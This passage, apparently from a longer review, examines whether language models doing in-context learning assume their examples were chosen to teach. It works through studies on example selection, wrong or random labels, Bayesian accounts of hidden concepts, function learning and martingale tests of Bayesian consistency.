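These recent results all come from models with public weights, so it is uncertain how far they apply to the leading proprietary systems of 2026.

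### Why a gain from good examples proves so little

The result on identifying examples does not by itself support the stronger claims. If a model does better when someone has picked examples that make the rule clear, it is not necessarily picking up on that person's intention, because a learner that knew nothing about the person would show the same gain.

Tong and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with two short lists. The first pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then leaves the USA's match blank. The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. The second pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul. Neither city is a capital, so only "largest city" fits.

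Suppose that the rule is "largest city" and that a learner starts out thinking the two rules equally likely. If the learner assumes weak sampling, the Japan and France examples leave both rules at a probability of 1/2, so it gives the right answer for the USA half of the time. The Australia example rules out "capital", because that rule gives Canberra instead of Sydney. Better examples therefore raise the learner's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, even though it still assumes that nobody chose them for a reason.

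A learner that assumes strong sampling does the same, because the size principle favours neither rule. Each rule pairs every country with one city, so the two are the same size.

Even a pedagogical learner does no better. Suppose there are $N$ countries, and in $A$ of them the capital is also the largest city. A teacher with the power $\alpha$ set at 1 shows a single pair to a learner who starts with even odds. An ambiguous pair would leave that learner with a belief of 1/2 in the right rule, and an unambiguous pair would raise it to 1. The teacher picks in proportion to these beliefs, so the chance of showing Japan is

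$$P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{Japan} \mid h) = \frac{\frac12}{\frac12 A + (N - A)} = \frac{1}{2N - A}.$$

This is the same whether $h$ is "capital" or "largest city". A helpful teacher of either rule would rather have shown Australia, so choosing Japan is equally surprising under both and leaves the odds unchanged. All three learners go from 1/2 to 1, so an experiment that compared only these two lists could not distinguish them.

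Tong and colleagues also illustrated this with actual networks in a controlled experiment. The hidden task was to add, subtract or multiply two numbers, with results wrapping round at 17 as hours do at 12. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it doesn't help identify the right one. For 242 of the 289 possible pairs, the three operations give three different results. Tong and colleagues varied the share of examples that came from these 242 pairs, and made 5 per cent of all the answers wrong.

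They first calculated what an ideal Bayesian learner would conclude. Its likelihood covers only the answers, given the inputs, and takes no account of why those inputs appeared. That amounts to weak sampling. A correct answer to one of the 242 pairs favours the true operation over either rival by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05/16} = 304 \text{ to } 1,$$

while (0, 0) favours nothing. When a quarter of the examples were informative, the learner still gave the wrong operations a combined probability of 7.5 per cent after eight examples, on average. When all of them were informative, that probability was practically zero.

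Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed the same pattern. After eight examples, their error in identifying the task was 45 per cent when a quarter of the examples were informative and 6 per cent when all were. Tong and colleagues had trained these networks only on inputs drawn uniformly at random, so the training gave them no basis for treating examples as chosen to help. The networks still benefited greatly from the kind of examples a helpful teacher would choose.

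### Examples built for an imagined learner

In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues tested GPT models on sets of examples optimised for teaching. The concepts were short programs that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another, written in a language with only seven instructions. They imagined a learner who always picks the shortest program that fits the examples. For each concept, they searched for the smallest set of examples, measured in bits, that would lead this learner to the right program. The size of that set is the concept's teaching size.

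The simplest concept, "print the first character", takes a single instruction. One example, in which the input 0 gives the output 0, is enough to teach it. Many other rules fit this example, such as "copy the whole string" or "always print 0", but the imagined learner ignores them because none has a shorter program.

Thirty volunteers, GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-3 each tried to learn eight concepts, whose programs were one to eight instructions long. They saw the minimal set of one to three examples, then two more examples, then another three, and answered the same five test questions at each stage. The largest GPT-3 model, set to give its most probable answer, had the highest average accuracy at every stage. The volunteers did about as well as GPT-2. Eight concepts is a small sample, and when Jaimovitch-López and colleagues gave the same model 300 concepts, its accuracy was much less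 impressive, averaging 18.4 per cent with the minimal sets, 30.9 with two more examples and 43.4 with all five extra ones. On programs of one or two instructions, accuracy rose from 37 to 75 per cent.

The imagined learner would have scored 100 per cent with the minimal sets alone. GPT-3 and the volunteers evidently ranked the possible rules in a different order. They may still have considered the teacher's purpose, but to benefit from it, they would have had to guess that the examples were meant for a learner who thinks in an obscure programming language.

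Success would not have shown that the models took the purpose of the examples into account either. The imagined learner takes the shortest program that fits the examples, without reasoning about a teacher, and does the same if the examples are picked at random. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues also ran tests without the optimised sets, but even a large advantage for the optimised sets would not show that the models considered why the examples were chosen, because examples can be chosen carefully for a learner that does not know anyone chose them.

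### The missing comparison

A gain from better examples therefore doesn't show that a model makes a sampling assumption. Testing for that requires keeping the examples the same and changing the story of where they came from. An even better test would vary the examples and the story separately, as Shafto and colleagues did with the widgets. Some prompts would contain identifying examples and others ambiguous ones. Within each group, half of the prompts would state that someone chose the examples to make the rule clear, and half that a program pulled them at random from a list. Comparing the two kinds of examples would measure how informative they are, but only comparing the two stories would bear on the stronger claims.

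Countries and cities would be a poor choice of rule, because all three learners give the same answers whatever they believe about how the examples were chosen. The fruit prompt is more suitable, because "red fruit" is a smaller concept than "fruit".

The test should concentrate on questions where the model could easily go either way, since Wang and colleagues found that many questions get the same result with almost any examples. Each order should appear equally often with each story, since order can change the answer. All the labels in the fruit prompt are "yes", so a model that copies frequent or recent labels will tend to accept the banana. But the same three labels appear under both stories, so copying alone cannot explain why a model would accept the banana under one and reject it under the other.

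## Why do wrong labels often change so little?

Changing the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, but putting wrong labels on the same examples often has little effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Most of the models did the task almost as well as they did with correct labels.

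Later work showed that this result depends heavily on the task, the model and the measure of performance. It also has less to do with how examples are selected than it first appears. It at first looks like evidence against the idea that models treat examples as the work of someone helpful, because a helpful teacher doesn't mislabel things.

### Random labels, unrelated inputs and random words

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and used each in two ways, for 12 set-ups in total. In the direct method, the model estimates how probable each label is given the input. In the channel method, it estimates how probable the input is given each label, and the answer is the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, but tested the two largest models on only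 six of them. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data.

Replacing gold labels (those marked correct in the dataset) with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Some random labels are correct by chance, about half of them if a task has two possible labels. Min and colleagues therefore also varied the share of correct labels, on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL (a version of GPT-2 with extra training on tasks laid out as demonstrations) kept 92 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, kept 97 per cent in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still did better than with no demonstrations.

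The exception may arise because wrong labels can give a model more information in classification. With two labels, 16 wrongly labeled examples all fit a simple rule, "give the opposite answer". With four options per question, a series of wrong answers shows that the correct option should be avoided, but not which of the other three to pick.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more than random labels did. The table shows the further drop from two of these changes, compared with demonstrations that had random labels but were otherwise normal.

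| Change to the demonstrations | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 (almost none for MetaICL with the direct method) |
| Random English words in place of the labels, direct method | 5 to 16 |
| Random English words in place of the labels, channel method | 0 to 2, with some small gains |

When the demonstrations had no labels, or no inputs, the models performed about as poorly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to format the answer. The model has already learned in training which label goes with which input.

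### Averages that hide large effects

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected that averaging over many datasets hides how much results vary between them. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Min and colleagues themselves report a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news sentences.

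To measure the effect more precisely, Yoo and colleagues varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy, $y$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. Over 17 classification datasets it averaged as much as 0.309, which means that each percentage point of labels changed from right to wrong lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. On that line, making half of the labels wrong lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and making all of them wrong lowers it by about 31. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 for the hate speech dataset.

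Their second measure compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of the demonstrations as a whole:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) measures how much of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels. If a model scores 50 per cent with no demonstrations, 70 with random labels and 80 with correct ones, its GLER is 10/30, or one third. On a chart that also shows the score of 50, the last 10 points can look unimportant, and Yoo and colleagues think this is partly why earlier work overlooked them.

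Wrong labels sometimes change little because the model does badly even with correct ones, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Yoo and colleagues found that where sensitivity to labels was below 0.1, the models struggled to classify anything well even with gold labels. Min and colleagues acknowledge that three of their models, used directly, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

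Sensitivity to wrong labels also depended on the set-up. It was lower with the channel method, with Zhao and colleagues' correction for label bias, and with prompts that described the task in more detail. It was higher with more demonstrations. Some of the sensitivity came from uneven datasets, where random labels also change how often each label appears, but much of it remained when Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, cite these two studies as an example of how different settings can produce seemingly conflicting conclusions.

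### Labels that contradict what a model knows

A model can learn little from random labels because they follow no rule, but reversing every label creates one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label, and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. With every label reversed, a model that ignored the change would keep its usual score, while one that followed it perfectly would score zero.

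Reversing every label barely changed small models' scores. But text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed GPT-3, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. It would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had always given the opposite of its usual answer, so it followed the reversed labels most of the time. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent.

Wei and colleagues attribute this ability to size, but some of their evidence doesn't isolate size well. They count the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model, despite its 175 billion parameters, because its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models, which may also have differed from GPT-3 in their training. The comparison within PaLM is better evidence because its three sizes were trained on the same data.

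Training also mattered. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. No size of Flan-PaLM scored below random guessing when every label was reversed. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, with a lead of 9.6 points at eight billion parameters. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning what a new label stands for, but also more likely to use a familiar one in its usual sense.

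Accuracy can also miss an effect too small to change the answer. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after correct demonstrations and 0.60 after wrong ones. The right label is the most probable both times, so accuracy stays the same. But the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label, falls from −0.05 to −0.51. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the two labels, rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits.

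*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured accuracy, log-likelihood and entropy for models from the LLaMA and Falcon families, averaging over 100 runs. When a model did better than guessing with ordinary labels, reversing the labels usually made its accuracy and log-likelihood significantly worse. Entropy also changed significantly. Wrong labels may therefore make a model less sure of its answers even when the answers seem unaffected.

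### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain much of this by separating two abilities. Task recognition means working out from the demonstrations which familiar task is wanted, then relying on earlier training to do it. Task learning means picking up a new relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations themselves. A model that only recognises tasks makes no use of which label goes with which input:

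$$p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{test}}$ is the new input and $y$ its label. Unlike the left side, the right side depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, not on how they are paired. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, even with the labels shuffled.

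Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of labels. A model can use both abilities with gold labels, but only recognition with random ones. For the third kind, they removed the task description and replaced each label with an abstract symbol, such as a number, so that the model had to learn from the pairs. They reassigned the symbols for every prompt because even "0" turned out to be biased towards "negative".

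Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. With eight randomly labeled demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance. When the labels were abstract symbols, adding demonstrations barely improved accuracy in small models but raised it steeply in large ones. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract symbols as with gold labels. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

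This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and under these conditions models rely mostly on recognition. The gap between gold and random labels widens as models get larger, because what they learn from the pairs is useful only when the labels are gold.

Task recognition and task learning are less distinct than their names suggest. A model that learns to write "1" for praise and "0" for blame has learned what the two symbols stand for, but it could already tell praise from blame. Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Mao and colleagues instead ask whether the rule that generates the data is new to the model. By that standard, it is unclear how much of models' success with abstract symbols counts as learning.

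The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the labels can affect more recent models considerably. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text. In one experiment, the models answered questions about features of simple shapes in pictures, such as their number, colour or position. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 81.1 per cent correctly with no demonstrations, but only 57.5 per cent after 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels. The two-billion-parameter version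 hardly changed, going from 63.7 to 63.4 per cent.

For the larger model, shuffled labels were much worse than no demonstrations, whereas Min and colleagues had found that even demonstrations with entirely wrong labels were better than none. A difference in the prompts may explain part of this. Wang, Wu and colleagues' questions already described the task and the form of the answer, so demonstrations had less to add. Min and colleagues normally used bare prompts, where demonstrations supplied that information even when their labels were wrong.

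Correct demonstrations, on the other hand, helped models answer correctly when a picture contradicted what is usual. A model will often answer two when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a peacock edited to have three. Across five tasks of this kind, 16 demonstrations raised the largest Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Models of around 30 billion parameters from five families also improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on both kinds of picture combined.

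The demonstrations overcame something the model had learned in training, but Wang, Wu and colleagues think they did so mostly by bringing out an ability it already had, rather than through task learning. The model can count legs, and the examples make clear that it should count them instead of recalling how many a peacock normally has. Demonstrations did not reliably help where the ability itself was weak, as in counting between 8 and 16 shapes. So a model can overcome a strong expectation by recognising a different familiar task.

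Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested whether training can make a model follow the labels in its prompt. They turned ordinary documents into exercises that define a label or rule and end with a question that can be answered only from the definition. In one exercise, California is renamed "Wisconsin" and the model has to give the state's new name. They trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on these exercises and, for comparison, another on the original documents.

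Afterwards, they tested both copies on classification tasks with made-up labels. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on a set of questions sorted by type, 17.2 on encyclopedia entries and 3.7 on questions from Yahoo. Accuracy also rose on all three when the real labels were swapped. A three-billion-parameter model improved on two of the three sets with made-up labels. So size alone does not determine how much a model ignores labels, at least among small models.

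The new skill was fairly narrow, as the exercises made no difference in a separate test. In that test, a prompt defined word endings for meanings such as "big" and "many", showed three of the four possible combinations on invented words, and left the fourth for the model to supply. Size was not decisive here either. Among 17 models without this training, Pythia-12B tended to copy an ending from the most similar example, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B usually preferred the correct combination.

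Neither study repeats Min and colleagues' comparison on ordinary text with a leading 2026 model, so it is uncertain how much random labels would reduce such a model's performance. The small losses that Min and colleagues found are best taken as a result about familiar tasks and the models of that time, and as an average with large exceptions.

### What would a pedagogical learner do with a wrong label?

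Suppose a prompt labels several rave reviews "negative". A pedagogical learner assumes that someone picked the examples to help, so it has two sensible responses. It can trust the labels and infer an unusual task, such as giving the opposite of the true sentiment, or it can suspect that the teacher is careless or confused and become less certain about what the examples are meant to convey. Answering as before, with the same confidence, doesn't fit either response well, but it does fit a learner that already knows how to judge sentiment and only needs to recognise the task. It is also consistent with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, in which evidence from the inputs can outweigh evidence from the labels.

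The result with random labels is still weak evidence against a learner that takes every label seriously. Imagine one that considers only two tasks, ordinary sentiment and reversed sentiment, and expects a tenth of the labels to be mistakes. Each label then favours the task it fits by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If $w$ of 16 labels are wrong by the ordinary rule, together they favour the reversed task by

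$$\frac{9^{w}}{9^{16-w}} = 9^{2w-16} \text{ to } 1.$$

With eight wrong labels the factor is 1, so the evidence cancels out and the learner keeps its initial belief. If it began by thinking the ordinary task a million times more likely than the reversed one, it would need at least 12 wrong labels to favour the reversed task. Random labelling produces that many less than 4 per cent of the time, so this learner would nearly always give the ordinary answers, just as a learner that ignored the labels would.

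Sixteen wrong labels are a much better test because they favour the reversed task by about 1.9 quadrillion to 1, so the same learner would switch. When all the labels were wrong, MetaICL carried on almost as if they were right, while text-davinci-002 mostly switched to the reversed task.

Even so, a model that switches need not be a pedagogical learner. Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling are assumptions about how someone picked the items. In their basic form, all three take the labels to be correct, and how often to expect mistakes is a separate assumption. If learners expect the same rate of mistakes, and the same reviews are equally likely to appear whether the task is ordinary or reversed sentiment, they should respond to wrong labels in the same way under any of the three sampling assumptions. A model that just continues the pattern in its prompt would also switch, whether the labels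 came from a teacher or a faulty program.

A model that ignores the labels could still infer something from the choice of items. Min and colleagues changed the labels but kept the reviews, so a model could still have treated the reviews as chosen to indicate a task. Performance drops when the inputs are unrelated, which shows that the items matter, but not that the model assumes anything about who picked them.

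An experimenter could tell a model in one prompt that the labels came from an expert, and in another that they came from a careless volunteer. This would test whether the model adjusts its trust in the labels, but not whether it makes an assumption about how the examples were chosen.

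## Do Bayesian accounts of in-context learning assume that examples were chosen?

Film reviews with the wrong labels can still indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, because the reviews themselves are evidence. The theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) allows for this. It treats the inputs in a prompt as draws from text about the concept, which is close to strong sampling. Studies that train networks to learn mathematical functions instead draw the inputs without regard to the function, which is weak sampling. Neither approach models someone choosing examples to help a learner.

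### Documents with a hidden concept

In Xie and colleagues' theory, every document that a language model learns from has a concept, $\theta$, that the reader can't see. A random process first picks the concept, then generates the document with a hidden Markov model, which moves from one hidden state to the next and produces a word at each. The concept sets the probability of each move. In short biographies, for instance, a name usually leads to a nationality, and the nationality to an occupation.

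A model that predicts such documents well has to work out which concept lies behind the text so far. It can then do the same with a prompt. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In the theory, the probability of an answer $y$ is an average over concepts:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

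Suppose that, after reading the prompt, the model gives the biography concept a probability of 0.9 and a single rival concept 0.1. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.1 under the second, its overall probability is the weighted average, 0.73. As more examples point to the same concept, that concept dominates the average.

A prompt is odd text, though. A biography moves on from a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable in the training text and could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the right concept, $\theta^*$, if the following holds for every rival $\theta$:

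$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in each example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly token $j$ favours the right concept over the rival on average, on a logarithmic scale. The two terms on the right limit the misleading evidence that can come from the start of an example and from the delimiter, such as a line break, that separates it from the previous one. When the condition holds, each example adds net evidence for the right concept on average. If each example favoured the right concept by 2 to 1, ten examples would favour it by 1,024 to 1. With unlimited examples, the model's most probable answer is the best one possible.

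The sum covers all the tokens in an example, so the input counts as evidence as well as the label, and longer inputs help. When a rival concept is too similar for the condition to hold, Xie and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

The proof also assumes that the model has learned the training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

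### Testing the theory on artificial text

Xie and colleagues tested whether actual networks behave this way using GINC, a small dataset they generated with 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens and five concepts. They trained transformers and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, on this dataset, then prompted them with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones.

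With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 words, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers scored 60.2, 81.2 and 84.7 per cent, and the LSTM scored 95.8 per cent. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted ordinary documents equally well, so Xie and colleagues take the larger one's higher score as a sign that size helps in-context learning in some way beyond improving that prediction. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap a good deal.

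In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, and when the transitions between hidden states were random. It also failed when the prompts used concepts that were absent from training, as one would expect if the model can only identify concepts it was trained on.

Large models seem less limited than this. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the theory describes an experiment in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to respond to a sport with an animal and to a vegetable with a sport. This task is very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The post suggests that a model might handle such tasks by combining familiar parts, such as a known set of categories and a general ability to swap labels.

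### An input term and a label term

The role of the inputs is easiest to see by comparing two possible tasks, $A$ and $B$. If the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ are independent once the task is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \underbrace{\prod_i \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}}_{\text{input term}} \times \underbrace{\prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}}_{\text{label term}}$$

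A learner that models inputs and labels jointly uses both the input term and the label term, while one that models only the labels, given the inputs, leaves out the input term. Leaving it out has the same effect as assuming weak sampling, which sets the input term to 1.

Suppose that a prompt contains four film reviews. Task $A$ is to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and task $B$ is some other task with the same two labels. Each review is 10 times likelier to appear under $A$ than under $B$. Under $A$, a given label has a probability of 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. Under $B$, it has a probability of 0.5 either way. Each correct label therefore favours $A$ by a factor of 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies the odds by 0.2. If two of the four labels are wrong, the label term is

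$$1.8^2 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.13.$$

If the two tasks were equally likely at first, a learner that uses only the labels favours $B$ by nearly 8 to 1. The input term is $10^4$, so a learner that uses both the labels and the inputs favours $A$ by about 1,296 to 1.

| Wrong labels out of four | Odds from labels alone | Odds from inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 to 1 for A | 104,976 to 1 for A |
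| 1 | 1.2 to 1 for A | 11,664 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 7.7 to 1 for B | 1,296 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 69 to 1 for B | 144 to 1 for A |
| 4 | 625 to 1 for B | 16 to 1 for A |

Even when every label is wrong, the learner that also uses the inputs still infers that the task is to judge film reviews. The Stanford AI Lab similarly explains Min and colleagues' results with random labels. Random labels remove only the evidence in the pairing of inputs and labels, and the rest of the prompt still helps identify the task.

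The input term could not distinguish $A$ from a reversed-sentiment task, since the same reviews would be equally likely under both. Only the labels and the prior could distinguish the two tasks.

### How close is this to strong sampling?

Strong sampling is a special case of the joint account. If a concept has $|h|$ members and each appears equally often in its text, every example contributes a factor of $1/|h|$ to the input probability, and the size principle follows.

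But modelling inputs and labels jointly doesn't guarantee the size principle. Take the strawberry, the cherry and the raspberry again, and suppose there are 40 kinds of fruit, 10 of them red. If text about "red fruit" lists only red fruit and text about "fruit" lists all kinds, the three examples favour the narrow rule by $4^3$, or 64 to 1. If the text instead marks each item on a mixed shopping list yes or no, the same items are equally likely under both rules, so the input term is 1 even though the learner has a full joint model. Which case applies depends on the kinds of documents in the training data.

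The theory also has the awkward consequence that the test input in the last line of the prompt is evidence about the concept, because Xie and colleagues' process generates it in the same way as the examples. In human experiments, by contrast, learners assume that the examples come from the concept but that the test item can come from anywhere. If text about "red fruit" lists only red fruit, a banana in the last line is strong evidence against that rule. Every item in such a list also gets a "yes", so the natural continuation after "banana" would be "yes" too.

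To reject the banana, a model would need to have learned from text in which the examples come from inside the concept and the questions come from outside it, as in some lessons and quizzes. The theory could in principle cover this by treating "red fruit, as taught in a lesson" and "red fruit, as marked on a shopping list" as different hidden concepts with different input probabilities. Xie and colleagues don't extend it this way. Their examples are drawn independently, and the probability of an input reflects how often it occurs in a kind of text, regardless of how much it would help a learner.

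### Learning functions from random inputs

A second group of studies trains networks from scratch on numbers instead of text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters to learn linear functions. Each function multiplies each of the 20 numbers in an input $x$ by the matching weight in a hidden list $w$ and adds up the results. A prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input.

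With 20 examples, the standard method of least squares finds the weights exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The network can't have done this by reusing a similar function from training, because even the closest of the about 32 million functions it was trained on would have given an error of around 0.2.

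Garg and colleagues drew the inputs and the weights independently of each other, which is weak sampling, so the transformer could not improve its predictions by inferring anything from the choice of inputs. It remained fairly accurate even when the examples came from one region and the test input from another.

The same assumption appears in Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on a limited number of linear functions and compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner that considers only those functions. The ideal learner averages the weights of the training functions, giving function $i$ a share proportional to

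$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{j} \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the outputs. The share depends on how well the function predicts each output from its input. It contains no factor for the probability of the input, so this is a label term without an input term.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers closely matched this learner, doing well on those functions and badly on new ones. They matched it less closely as the number of functions grew, and their behaviour changed sharply somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Beyond that point, they behaved increasingly like ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights, and could learn functions that were not in their training data.

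Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the networks no longer behaved as if the training functions were the only possible ones. But ridge regression is the ideal Bayesian method for a learner who considers every linear function possible and expects small weights. The prior changed, or something equivalent to it did. The ideal learners on both sides of the threshold assume weak sampling.

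Mao and colleagues classify studies by whether the rule behind the data is new to the model. They call Xie and colleagues' theory "skill recognition" and the studies by Garg and Raventós "skill learning". This division mostly matches the difference in sampling assumptions, but it doesn't have to, since one could also train a network on functions whose inputs depend on the function. The results on functions come from small networks trained for that purpose, so they don't show which assumption a large language model has learned from ordinary text.

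### Adding a teacher

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, used the idea of a hidden concept to choose better demonstrations. For each task, they added ten new tokens to the vocabulary of GPT2-large and trained only the numbers that represent these tokens, until adding the tokens to an input helped the model do the task. The tokens then stood in for the concept.

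Next, Wang and colleagues took 100 random examples from the training data and measured the probability the model assigned to the concept's tokens after reading each one. They used the four highest-scoring examples as demonstrations. This is the teacher's rule from the model of teaching, in the limit as the power $\alpha$ goes to infinity. They simplified the rule by scoring each example separately, and they acknowledge that some examples may work well only in combination.

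Across eight classification datasets and eight GPT models, these demonstrations gave 12.5 per cent higher accuracy, in relative terms, than random ones. All eight models used the examples that GPT2-large had picked. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained tokens with random words from the vocabulary, the advantage disappeared. On 200 mathematical word problems, ChatGPT scored 76.5 per cent with random demonstrations, 78.1 with ones similar to the question, and 81.2 with ones chosen by this method using a version of Llama 2. ChatGPT therefore solved only about nine more problems with the chosen demonstrations than with random ones.

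In Wang and colleagues' theory, a selection procedure acts as a teacher by choosing the demonstrations, but the model does not take into account that they were chosen. Its belief in a concept depends only on the demonstrations it sees. A pedagogical learner would also consider which examples the teacher had passed over.

The theory allows for both weak sampling and something like strong sampling, depending on the task. In the first case, the input arises independently of the concept, and the two together determine the label. In the second, the label comes first and the input depends on both the label and the concept, as with film reviews, whose writers usually have an opinion before they start writing. The inputs without their labels are evidence about the concept only in the second case.

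Wang and colleagues chose whichever version gave higher accuracy with random demonstrations. They used the second for sentiment, topics and emotions, and the first for judging grammar and detecting hate speech. The choice reflects which way of querying the models worked better, so it is at most indirect evidence of the assumptions implicit in the models' predictions.

### Are models Bayesian at all?

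These theories would be less useful if models didn't update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this by checking whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another.

Bayesian accounts start from exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples doesn't affect their joint probability. For example, if coin tosses are independent and the coin stays the same, heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. Conversely, a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that if a learner's predictions are exchangeable for sequences of any length, they are equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden quantity, with independent draws once that quantity is fixed.

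Exchangeability implies a condition called the martingale property, which is easier to test:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

The left side is the prediction for the next item after $n$ observations, and the right side is the prediction for an item further ahead. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin. It predicts the next toss, then generates 25 more tosses and predicts the one after those. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the later prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should equal the first.

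Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they did not run every test on every model. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian learner.

| Data in the prompt | Items invented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 | Mostly within the range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 | More frequent departures |
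| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 | Clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
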